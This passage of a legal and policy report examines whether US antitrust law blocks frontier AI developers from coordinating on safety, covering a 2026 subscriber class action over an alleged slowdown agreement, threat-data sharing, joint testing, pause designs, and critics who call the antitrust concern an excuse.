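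Some experts opposed special treatment for AI developers. One wrote that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate AI in advance instead. Another conceded that, without an exemption, legal risk might deter useful cooperation, but thought this too small a reason to "clutter the law" with exceptions. That expert suggested using a standard-setting organization, which would work better for common safety tests than for an agreement on how fast to train models.

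The experts' most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. One asked for business review letters and advisory opinions, stressed that they should be prompt, and noted that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a business review letter was well suited to the problem but doubted that the current agencies would handle it well. Only one of the quoted experts seemed open to a formal exemption, writing that explicit coordination required "an exemption or guidance" to avoid a slippery slope.

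One expert questioned the claim that existing law can simply weigh safety against competition, because doing so may conflict with *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defense for restraining competition. The expert also argued that agencies and courts lack the expertise for such weighing, and that if they made an exception for safety, companies could ask for others based on whatever social goals were in fashion. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can amend guidance more easily as technology changes. But if the expert is right about the 1978 case, then even if agencies promised in guidance not to challenge an agreed slowdown, a court would still have to follow the Supreme Court's decision if a customer sued.

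## Does the September 2026 class action bear out the stated risk?

The class action shows that a developer who talks publicly about a joint slowdown can quickly face a lawsuit, but not yet that the developer would lose. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. By early December the court had apparently not ruled on whether the subscribers have a valid claim.

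### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of other paid subscribers to those services, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A judge would first have to certify the class by finding that the subscribers' claims have enough in common for one case.

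The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay. They say that if the leading companies improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to, subscribers get less for their money. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) identifies the case as *Buist v. Anthropic* and describes the alleged deal as an output restriction, in which the companies limit how fast their models improve rather than how many units they sell. Hetzscholdt credits the text to ChatGPT-5.6, so its details are less reliable than those in the press reports.

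Reporters focused on the alleged agreement and wrote little about the relief the subscribers want. Federal law allows private plaintiffs to seek treble damages for past losses and an injunction against threatened losses.

The subscribers accept that any one company may slow down for safety reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in The Indian Express).

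In another passage, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers who sued argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". This closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the 1978 engineers' case, so if the subscribers prove that the companies agreed to slow down, the companies would have difficulty defending the agreement on safety grounds.

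### The statements they use as evidence

The subscribers trace the coordination to the July letter from employees of the frontier developers, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Individual employees signed the letter and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* wrongly says that the labs themselves signed it. The letter helps the subscribers mainly by supplying a motive for an agreement.

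The plaintiffs can use Amodei's call for coordination in a similar way. But he also asked the government for a waiver before certain conversations took place, which suggests he did not think the companies had already reached an agreement.

In his first reply, on 12 September, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but his only definite promise was to admit embedded evaluators. Their presence does not limit what a company can build or sell. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The preceding sentence was about consistent federal safety requirements, so he may have meant only that OpenAI would start showing the public that its models were safe, though out of context the remark can sound like a decision to go ahead with a joint slowdown.

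Lehane's remark may help the subscribers more, because he confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been talking privately about safety for weeks. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs also allege that a working group had operated since July. He adds that WIRED reported, before the suit, that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law. If so, OpenAI took the legal risk more seriously in private than Altman and Lehane suggested in public. Asking does not show that OpenAI had agreed to anything, since a careful company would ask before deciding.

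### Is a public endorsement an agreement?

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but each could have had its own reasons. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough. If plaintiffs don't state such facts, the judge will dismiss the case before they can demand the defendants' internal documents.

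The four subscribers can cite an explicit proposal, public replies and private talks, as well as similar conduct. Their difficulty is that Altman and Musk shared Amodei's opinion, whereas Section 1 requires them to have agreed to do something, such as hold back a model or cap the computing power used to train it. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not mention any action.

In a recent case about university admissions, students accused 32 private colleges of agreeing not to compete for applicants whom another college had admitted early. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case proceed against the colleges and treated a joint public statement as direct evidence of an agreement, as National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* explains. The colleges that adopted the statement had agreed to honor commitments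 made to other colleges, so it set out what each should do when a rival had admitted an applicant. The AI executives' replies, by contrast, did not set out when any company should release a model or how much to train it.

The judge also let the case proceed against colleges that had not joined the statement, partly because they allegedly shared lists of admitted students and withdrew applications. SpaceXAI is in a roughly similar position, since Lehane did not mention it as part of the private talks. But the students could describe what these colleges had done, whereas the main public evidence against SpaceXAI is Musk's post.

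Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence usually rely on parallel conduct and "plus factors", meaning circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. On 4 September 2026 a judge in Illinois let a price-fixing case proceed against 12 makers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes at least seven alleged rounds of price increases, totaling about 30 percent, by defendants who held 85 percent or more of the market. In the first round, the companies allegedly all raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase.

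The AI market is also concentrated, and its leaders had made public announcements close together. But six days after Amodei's essay, the four companies had had almost no time to slow down in parallel. They did not clearly do so that autumn either, when Anthropic postponed a training run while Google kept releasing models. An agreement would still count even if nobody carried it out, but without matching conduct the subscribers' case depends heavily on what the companies said to one another.

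The content of private talks also matters. On 2 September a New York judge dismissed price-fixing claims against makers of concrete and cement additives, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs had described communications among French executives, but the judge found that these were evidence of a conspiracy in France, not in the United States. By similar reasoning, talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about testing for dangerous capabilities would be evidence of cooperation on testing, and the subscribers would need more evidence to connect the talks to slower development.

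Judge Amit Mehta said that "an expectation is not an agreement" when he ruled for Google in a dispute with publishers (quoted in TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). The publishers had expected Google to send them readers in return for their articles. According to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, Mehta noted that they had not described any communications in which the two sides negotiated such a deal. The AI subscribers do allege communications, but they too must show that the companies did more than expect one another to slow down.

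The public record offers strong evidence that the companies talked but weak evidence that they agreed on a slowdown. A judge could still find an agreement plausible enough to let the subscribers examine the companies' emails, meeting notes and training plans. The companies would then face large legal costs even if they had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court recognized in *Twombly* that defendants may settle weak cases to avoid such costs.

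If Amodei only invited his rivals to join him and none accepted, he did not violate Section 1. The FTC has treated some unaccepted invitations to collude as unfair competition under the FTC Act, but private plaintiffs cannot sue under that law.

### Are calls for regulation protected?

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, protects people and companies from antitrust liability for petitioning the government. In the 1961 case, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign, even though the railroads acted together and wanted to weaken a competitor. The doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a baseless petition meant only to harass a rival.

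This protection easily covers Amodei's request for a waiver, the companies' calls for federal rules, and OpenAI's reported approach to Congress. Much of the July letter was also a petition, since the employees asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers have largely avoided this defense by accepting that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption.

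The doctrine would not protect a private slowdown that accompanied the petition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect their boycott, even though they were seeking a change in the law. Labs A and B could therefore ask Congress together for a 60-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor, but they could not safely agree to stop all training until Congress acted.

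The legal protection for lobbying is also limited when companies write rules in a private body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private standards association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. State and local governments routinely adopted the code, but the Court refused to treat the association as a government. Frontier developers who agreed on limits in their own standards body would face the same problem, even if they hoped that Congress would later adopt those limits. A judge may also admit protected lobbying as evidence of companies' intent, so a lawful statement can still help a plaintiff prove a private agreement.

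### Can subscribers show that they lost anything?

To recover damages, a private plaintiff who proves an illegal agreement must also show that its loss stems from the part of the defendant's conduct that reduces competition. The US Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990) that this requirement applies even when the conduct is per se illegal.

The subscribers easily meet part of this test, because they are customers in the market that the companies allegedly restrained, and a worse product for the same price is a recognized antitrust harm. They will have more trouble showing that they were harmed. A person who paid for Claude in September received the model that Anthropic was then selling. To claim a loss, that person must show that a better model would have arrived sooner without the agreement and estimate what it would have been worth.

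For example, suppose an agreement delayed a better model by two months, and each subscriber would have valued the improvement at $5 a month. Each would have lost $10, so three million subscribers would have lost $30 million, which the court would treble to $90 million. Every figure is open to dispute. The subscribers would also have to exclude delays unrelated to the agreement, such as OpenAI's decision to pause some training after the July incident. They would not have to calculate past losses to get an injunction, but they would still have to show that the alleged agreement threatened them with harm.

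ChatGPT subscribers had already brought a related claim against Microsoft. In the *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), filed on 13 October, they challenged Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, arguing that restrictions on OpenAI's supply of computing power had limited output and raised the cost of the service. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft seeks dismissal of antitrust claims involving OpenAI pricing*, Microsoft replied that the claim was speculative and that the subscribers had bought from OpenAI, not Microsoft. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid, 2026) reported that a California federal judge had thrown out the antitrust claim.

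The *Buist* subscribers bought directly from the companies they are suing, so Microsoft's second argument would not help those companies. The objection that the claims are speculative could hurt the subscribers more than it hurt the ChatGPT users, who complained about prices they had already paid.

### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

The four companies did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the suit. The first reported court dispute was over procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court decides a dispute. Companies often require arbitration in their terms of service, usually with each customer bringing a claim alone. On 27 October the subscribers urged the judge to refuse SpaceXAI's requests (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

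Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case. SpaceXAI has a lot at stake because each member of an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for all the losses the conspiracy caused, including losses to other members' customers. The ruling affects how the case will proceed but does not show whether the companies agreed to slow down.

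Terms of service may not reliably protect developers anyway. On 22 October, a judge in the same district refused to order arbitration in a separate suit over automatic renewals of Grok subscriptions. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) explains that xAI had not given the plaintiff reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms when he opened his account in March 2025. The result might differ for a customer who saw another sign-up page.

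### How much does the filing prove?

The subscribers sued before the companies had announced any joint limit on training or release, which supports Amodei's view that even discussing a slowdown carries legal risk. OpenAI was among the companies sued, although Altman had been confident that it could start without an antitrust exemption.

But such a case is easy to start. This one took only four customers and a willing law firm, and a judge does not assess the merits before the plaintiffs file. Large AI developers also attract suits whichever course they take. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering the public.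 A developer that avoids every joint safety measure may therefore lower its antitrust risk but become more likely to be sued over safety.

The choice of defendants also indicates that the subscribers were objecting to a supposed promise to compete less, not to the exchange of safety information. They sued SpaceXAI, which is not a member of the FMF but whose chief executive had endorsed pacing, and left out Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all exchange safety information with rivals through the forum. Even a complete victory for the subscribers would leave the legal position on exchanging jailbreaks and threat data much the same.

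## How specific was the legal risk that developers described?

Developers described the legal risk in general terms. They and the FMF referred to antitrust law as a whole, without naming Section 1, the per se rule or anyone who might sue. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, said antitrust concerns had prevented a conversation, but no one else reported that such concerns had prevented anything. Lawyers who have analyzed the same kinds of cooperation are more specific. They consider most exchanges of threat data and most joint tests probably lawful, but they warn that a court might rule an agreed pause illegal whatever its purpose.

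### What the statements named

The comparison in the table is original to this report. It covers statements in which a developer or the FMF presented antitrust law as an obstacle or sought relief from it, and it draws only on published quotations and reports. OpenAI has no row of its own because Altman and Lehane said in September 2026 that the company would not wait for an exemption and did not need a waiver to discuss safety.

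| Statement | Cooperation said to be blocked or in doubt | Rule of law named | Likely enforcer named | Project reported as stopped | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to NTIA, June 2023 | Coordination on safety standards | "Antitrust laws" | None | None | Guidance |
| FMF, written testimony, June 2026 | Sharing security information, especially about distillation | Antitrust and export control law | None | None | Guidance |
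| FMF, spoken testimony, June 2026 | Discussing how to recognize and counter distillation | Antitrust law | None | A conversation about countermeasures, never held | Clearer guidance |
| Google, endorsing the Schiff–Banks bill, July 2026 | Sharing threat intelligence; common standards and benchmarks | None beyond the bill itself | None | None | A statutory exemption |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Some safety discussions; limits on the pace of development | "Antitrust restrictions" | None | None | A narrow waiver or government mediation |
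| AI companies' approaches to Congress and regulators, as Law360 reported in October 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | Antitrust liability in general | Not reported | Not reported | A broad exemption |

The developers described the government as a source of relief, not as a possible opponent in court, and they did not mention private plaintiffs. But paying subscribers sued over the alleged slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The omission matters because guidance from the Department of Justice would do little to stop a subscriber from suing.

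Over three years, developers went from asking for guidance to asking for a broad exemption, partly because the cooperation they wanted had changed from setting standards to slowing development. They did not describe the legal risk any more precisely, although detailed analysis was available. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make their claims about AI verifiable, listed the harms to competition that might follow when labs cooperate: weaker competition on price or output, slower progress and more uniform products. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation under EU competition law and suggested precautions for those that might conflict with it.

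### Sharing threat indicators

If Lab A sends Lab B a list of malicious prompts and network addresses, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the exchange. The 2015 cybersecurity act could exempt it altogether while that law is in force. The text that Felstead quotes limits the exemption to information that helps deal with a threat to an information system or its data, so a careful lab would record which system each item was meant to protect.

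Antitrust risk rises as the data reveal more about customers or strategy. WilmerHale's *Ryan Danks, John O'Toole And Nancy Stephen Examine Antitrust Risks* (2026) draws lessons from two Department of Justice cases, against Agri Stats, which compiles data for meat producers, and RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Both cases raised concerns about detailed, nonpublic and strategically valuable information. The settlements specified how far the companies must aggregate data and how old the data must be.

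These precautions suit price statistics better than threat data. A six-month-old list of an attacker's addresses is nearly useless, and so is an average of many attackers' behavior. Labs have to share recent, specific information, so they must instead reduce the risk by limiting the subject of the exchange and what the recipient may do with the information, as the FMF's agreement does.

Panelists at the American Bar Association's 2026 antitrust meeting thought that enforcers will pursue an information exchange as a per se violation when they believe the evidence shows collusive intent, according to the law firm Axinn. If Lab A's email about malicious prompts also proposed that neither lab cut its subscription price, the information about prompts would not protect the pricing proposal. The panelists also thought that an exchange that would be illegal between people is still illegal when an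 algorithm carries it out. Automated matching of account records therefore lowers the risk only if it limits what each lab learns about the other.

### Joint safety testing

A court would probably also judge joint testing under the rule of reason. Felstead cites an opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), which held that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". Two labs that build a test together, and learn more from it than either could alone, fit that description well. The Mercatus Center comment to the agencies lists safety testing among the kinds of collaboration that are often good for competition.

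The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 carried little antitrust risk. Felstead explains that each company ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, so neither needed to learn much about the other's future products. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because the developer could fix faults before they harmed anyone. But it could reveal a rival's plans, so the labs would need safeguards such as an outside tester. A written contract would also help, because the research statute guarantees rule-of-reason treatment only if there is one.

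A lawful testing program can also lead to agreements that have nothing to do with testing. In Felstead's example, two labs avoid duplicating work by having one serve only businesses and the other only consumers. This is market division, which courts treat as per se illegal. He also imagines labs agreeing not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford safety research. That would be price fixing, even if they sincerely meant to spend the money on safety. By contrast, one lab could lawfully run the biology tests and the other the cybersecurity tests, as long as both remained free to sell to anyone.

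The legal risk also depends on how many companies take part. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that agreements judged under the rule of reason generally cannot harm competition unless the companies have market power. The withdrawn guidelines' safety zone for research required at least three independent rival efforts. If six labs could do advanced safety research, a program among three of them would therefore have qualified, but one among four would not. The larger program could still be lawful, but its lawyers would have to make the full case that it was.

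### A common release standard

How antitrust law classifies a common standard depends on whether the standard only measures models or also restricts their release. If labs A and B adopt the same test of how well a model can break into software, and each decides for itself what to do with the score, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. If they also promise not to release any model that scores above 60 until it passes a certification, they have restricted what each may sell. That promise resembles the capability checkpoint that Holland & Knight describes in its analysis of Amodei's plan.

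A court could treat the checkpoint as an output restriction or as a reasonable part of a wider collaboration on safety. Holland & Knight considers the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason decisive for such agreements, so the labs would put much of their effort into arguing for the rule of reason. Their case would be stronger if the standard set a level of safety instead of a date, evidence supported the threshold, and a lab that met it early could release its model at once.

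Developers' position would be weaker if only the leading labs wrote the standard and set requirements that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Mondaq's legal note *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep their decision-making independent, adopt safeguards on participation and governance, and assess whether the arrangement could shut others out. A common standard could also make products more alike, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists as a harm. If every lab had to use the same safeguard, none would gain by inventing a better one.

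Working through a standards body would give the labs only limited protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to the body itself while it develops standards, but the Act's definition of such a body excludes the companies that take part in it. Labs A and B could therefore still face a per se claim over their own promise to follow the standard. The definition also requires openness, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which a private committee of leading labs would probably lack.

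### An agreed pause

An agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. Holland & Knight writes that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction because it limits the quantity, quality or pace of production. The firm thinks a safety justification would probably not save the agreement if the court found it a "naked" restraint, one whose sole purpose is to restrict production. The labs would argue that their purpose was safety and that lower output was only a side effect. But a judge could find the agreement per se illegal without asking whether the labs' cause was good, as the Supreme Court did in 1990 with a boycott by Washington's defense lawyers.

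The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In a June 2026 article for *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers, once notified, would stop work on similar models. They would investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume when the models met agreed safety thresholds. According to Felstead's longer treatment of the scheme, the developers would also withhold related research papers. Withholding papers could add to the legal risk because it would also slow researchers outside the agreement.

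Felstead thinks the labs risk per se treatment if they contract with one another to do all this. He finds it more defensible for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells every lab when to stop. The labs would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and applied objective tests, with no discretion over the result. But Lab B would still stop developing its own model because Lab A's model had failed.

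A court could find that the labs agreed with each other even if each signed a separate contract with an auditor. Under a "hub-and-spoke" theory, a plaintiff argues that competitors made one agreement through a shared intermediary. Axinn reports that lawyers disagreed about how to apply this theory to competitors who use the same pricing software: some favored the per se rule and others the rule of reason. The labs could face the same dispute because an AI auditor would coordinate when its clients stop work, even though it does not recommend prices.

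An effective pause agreement is also easier to prove in court. Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection that make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Those terms would give a plaintiff a very clear description of an agreement between competitors. If the labs left them vague, a plaintiff's case would be harder to prove, but each lab would have less reason to trust the others.

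### Why public safety is a weak defense

A pause could still be illegal even if a judge agreed to apply the rule of reason. Under the modern form of the test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way. The labs would have to make their safety argument at the second step, but a lower risk of catastrophe is not in itself a benefit to competition.

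The engineers' association in the 1978 case had the same difficulty. Felstead recounts that the Supreme Court called its safety argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Labs can present some safety work as good for competition. Customers can compare models more easily if every lab reports results on the same test, and a model that resists known attacks is a better product. These arguments support threat sharing and joint testing but not a pause, because the delay would hurt customers, while many of the people a pause protects may never buy an AI service.

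Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different. Its possible harms are catastrophic and widespread, and they fall largely on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. The labs would have to persuade a judge that the far larger scale of the danger justifies a different rule.

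### How the claims compare with the law

Amodei described a serious legal risk vaguely. The phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" could mean an exchange of jailbreaks, which probably needs no waiver, or a discussion of how much computing power each lab will use next year. An agreement on computing power could lead to treble damages and, at least in theory, to criminal charges. He also understated the problem by calling some coordination "legally challenging" without mentioning that a court might refuse to consider the safety argument at all.

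Anthropic's 2023 phrase "safety standards" could also mean anything from a common test to a promise to withhold any model that fails it. The guidance Anthropic requested would have been enough for a common test, but a binding promise to withhold models would need stronger legal protection.

Meserole's testimony made too broad a claim about conduct that is mostly lawful. FMF members could probably have compared how they recognize fraudulent accounts, and discussed countermeasures in general terms, with little risk as long as each company decided for itself whom to serve. Meserole still had a reason to call the law unclear. WilmerHale describes enforcers as moving away from clear, long-standing guidance on information exchange and toward judging each case on its facts. That makes it harder for a company's lawyer to approve an exchange quickly.

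OpenAI's reassurance was as vague as the other companies' warnings, because Lehane did not distinguish between discussing test results and discussing release dates. Miller is similarly optimistic but supports his view better, by pointing to existing legal routes.

The request that Law360 reported fits the law most closely. Companies would most clearly need an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, because neither an official's support nor a good motive would reliably protect them. An exemption for all AI safety work would also cover work that companies can probably already do legally.

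### What a fully specific claim would contain

A fully specific claim would identify the companies, what they planned to exchange or promise, the rule they feared breaking and the party likely to sue. It would also state what the companies did in response to the risk and why existing legal routes were inadequate. These details would show what remedy was needed.

In an invented example, Lab A reports that it and Lab B had planned to exchange the payment details of accounts that each had already suspended for suspected copying. Lab A's lawyers stopped the plan in April because a suspended customer could accuse the labs of a joint refusal to deal and demand treble damages. The lawyers also doubted that payment details counted as cyber threat indicators under the 2015 act, so the labs want Congress to add them to the definition. An antitrust official could answer this account point by point,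 and a member of Congress could draft an amendment from it.

The developers' published statements contain nothing so detailed, partly because abandoned plans leave few traces. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the harm from legal uncertainty lies mostly in collaborations that never occur, because companies narrow, delay or abandon them. Outsiders cannot easily count such cases, but someone inside each company would know about an abandoned plan and could describe the type of data or test involved without naming the other company.

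### Why lawyers might advise against publishing one

The September class action gives companies a good reason to say little. Stan reports that the complaint's factual claims rest entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The subscribers present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. A judge may reject both inferences, but even a request for permission can be used as evidence against a company.

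More detail would make such evidence more useful to a plaintiff. If Lab A announced that it would cap its next training run at a particular amount of computing power provided its rivals did the same, it would have made them an offer. Lab B could accept by adopting the same cap, without speaking to Lab A. A general call for "pacing" is much harder to accept in this way. A company that discloses part of its lawyer's advice may also lose the right to keep related advice confidential in court.

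Other reasons concern security and trade secrets. An AI company that explained which account data it could not share would tell copiers where its defenses were weak. Describing a canceled joint test in detail might reveal that an unreleased model existed or had a dangerous capability.

Companies may also hesitate to submit a detailed plan to the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The Department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided the procedure because the third response would leave them with more uncertainty and a fear of investigation. The Department also normally publishes the request with its answer.

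These concerns justify silence about a pause more than about threat data. Publishing the terms of a proposed slowdown could help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement, whereas a plan to exchange jailbreaks that was abandoned before it took effect was probably lawful. A company could omit the technical details and still name the category of information, the legal concern and the remedy it wanted. It could give the rest to the Department in the private meeting that Woodward offered.

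## Was antitrust a reason or an excuse?

Antitrust law gave frontier developers a real reason not to agree on a slowdown, but it doesn't justify their failing to slow down on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed some work and promised access to outside evaluators without first reaching an agreement with a rival. The evidence on sharing safety information is more mixed. Employees say company lawyers discourage it, but no developer appears to have publicly used the procedures that could have eased the lawyers' doubts.

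Critics who call antitrust an excuse make two different charges. Some say the law does not stop companies from slowing down, and executives cite it to avoid doing so. Others say the law stops companies from forming a cartel, and the companies talk about safety to have that restriction removed. The two charges conflict if they concern the same plan, because antitrust law is an obstacle to a cartel.

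### Sacks's reply to Amodei and Altman

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the first charge on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In a post on X (reproduced in Townhall, 2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and pace the frontier, because "You guys are the frontier." He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and that they claimed their lead was widening. He said they could slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission.

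Sacks was right that either company could slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but doing so is commercially difficult. If Lab A is two months ahead of Lab B and both progress at the same speed, Lab A can stop for six weeks and keep a lead of almost three weeks. If it stops for a year, it ends up ten months behind, and Lab B has the most capable model. The year's delay might make Lab A's model safer, but it would not slow progress at the frontier much.

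A duopoly does not solve this problem, because two labs can still overtake each other. It makes an agreement easier to reach but does not make it lawful. Sacks seemed to recommend one, writing that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If Amodei and Altman had taken him literally, they would have made the kind of agreement that Section 1 restricts, and encouragement from a presidential adviser would not have protected them from a private suit. Scripps News reported that paying subscribers sued five days later over an alleged agreement to slow down.

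Sacks's description of the market also looked more doubtful by November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google said that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had to consider at least one more competitor.

Sacks also questioned their motives. He argued that both companies faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punished unpredictable behavior. In his view, giving up some raw power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face incident. If so, companies don't need an agreement to be careful.

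That is a good explanation for a short delay to fix a known fault. It is less convincing for a delay of a year or more, because a company may lose its customers long before any harm occurs, and it cannot pay damages greater than its assets. Thezvi, who wants stronger measures than Amodei does, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

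### The charges of a ruse and a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the *Washington Monthly* on 7 October, calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in its summary. The summary also promises a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", so the objection is to the exemption, not to companies talking about safety.

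This objection is strong for talks about testing or threat data, since former officials and OpenAI's own policy chief also said that such cooperation needed no exemption. But a company may honestly ask for more protection than it needs because its lawyers are cautious. The word "ruse" also fits poorly with the request that Law360 reported on the same day, for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Companies would have good legal reasons to want that exemption, whatever their motives.

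The American Conservative makes the cartel argument most fully. It argues that pacing would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. The companies were under financial pressure. According to Townhall's 18 September column, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, and OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026.

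The magazine compares Amodei's plan with two historical episodes. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with government help. His plan would have covered only firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine likens to rules that apply only to frontier developers. Earlier, railroads had lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their rates. Once the rates were public, a member of the railroad cartel could not secretly undercut the others. The magazine argues embedded evaluators would help AI companies in the same way, by exposing any company that didn't go along with the others.

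The railroad comparison identifies a real risk, but an honest safety agreement would need the same inspectors, so their presence does not show what the companies intend. The financial motive does not show this either, because a company can save money by slowing down and also believe that its models are dangerous.

The remedies Amodei sought are more informative. A cartel would normally want to coordinate with as little outside control as possible, but he asked Congress to let the government block training and releases, including Anthropic's. The Townhall column had criticized his September essay for not mentioning product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In November, he wrote that companies should remain liable even if they comply with AI legislation.

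Regulation can still favor large companies. After the November essay, Sacks again accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. This may be a sound objection to the legislation, but it helps little in judging whether antitrust was an excuse, because Congress could pass these rules without changing antitrust law.

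The Townhall column weakens the claim that the legal problem was invented. It casts doubt on Amodei's reasons for wanting competitors to discuss how fast each will move, but accepts that such a discussion would carry a legal risk. It says he wanted the federal government present because he knew the discussion was "otherwise a Sherman Act problem".

### The evidence about company lawyers

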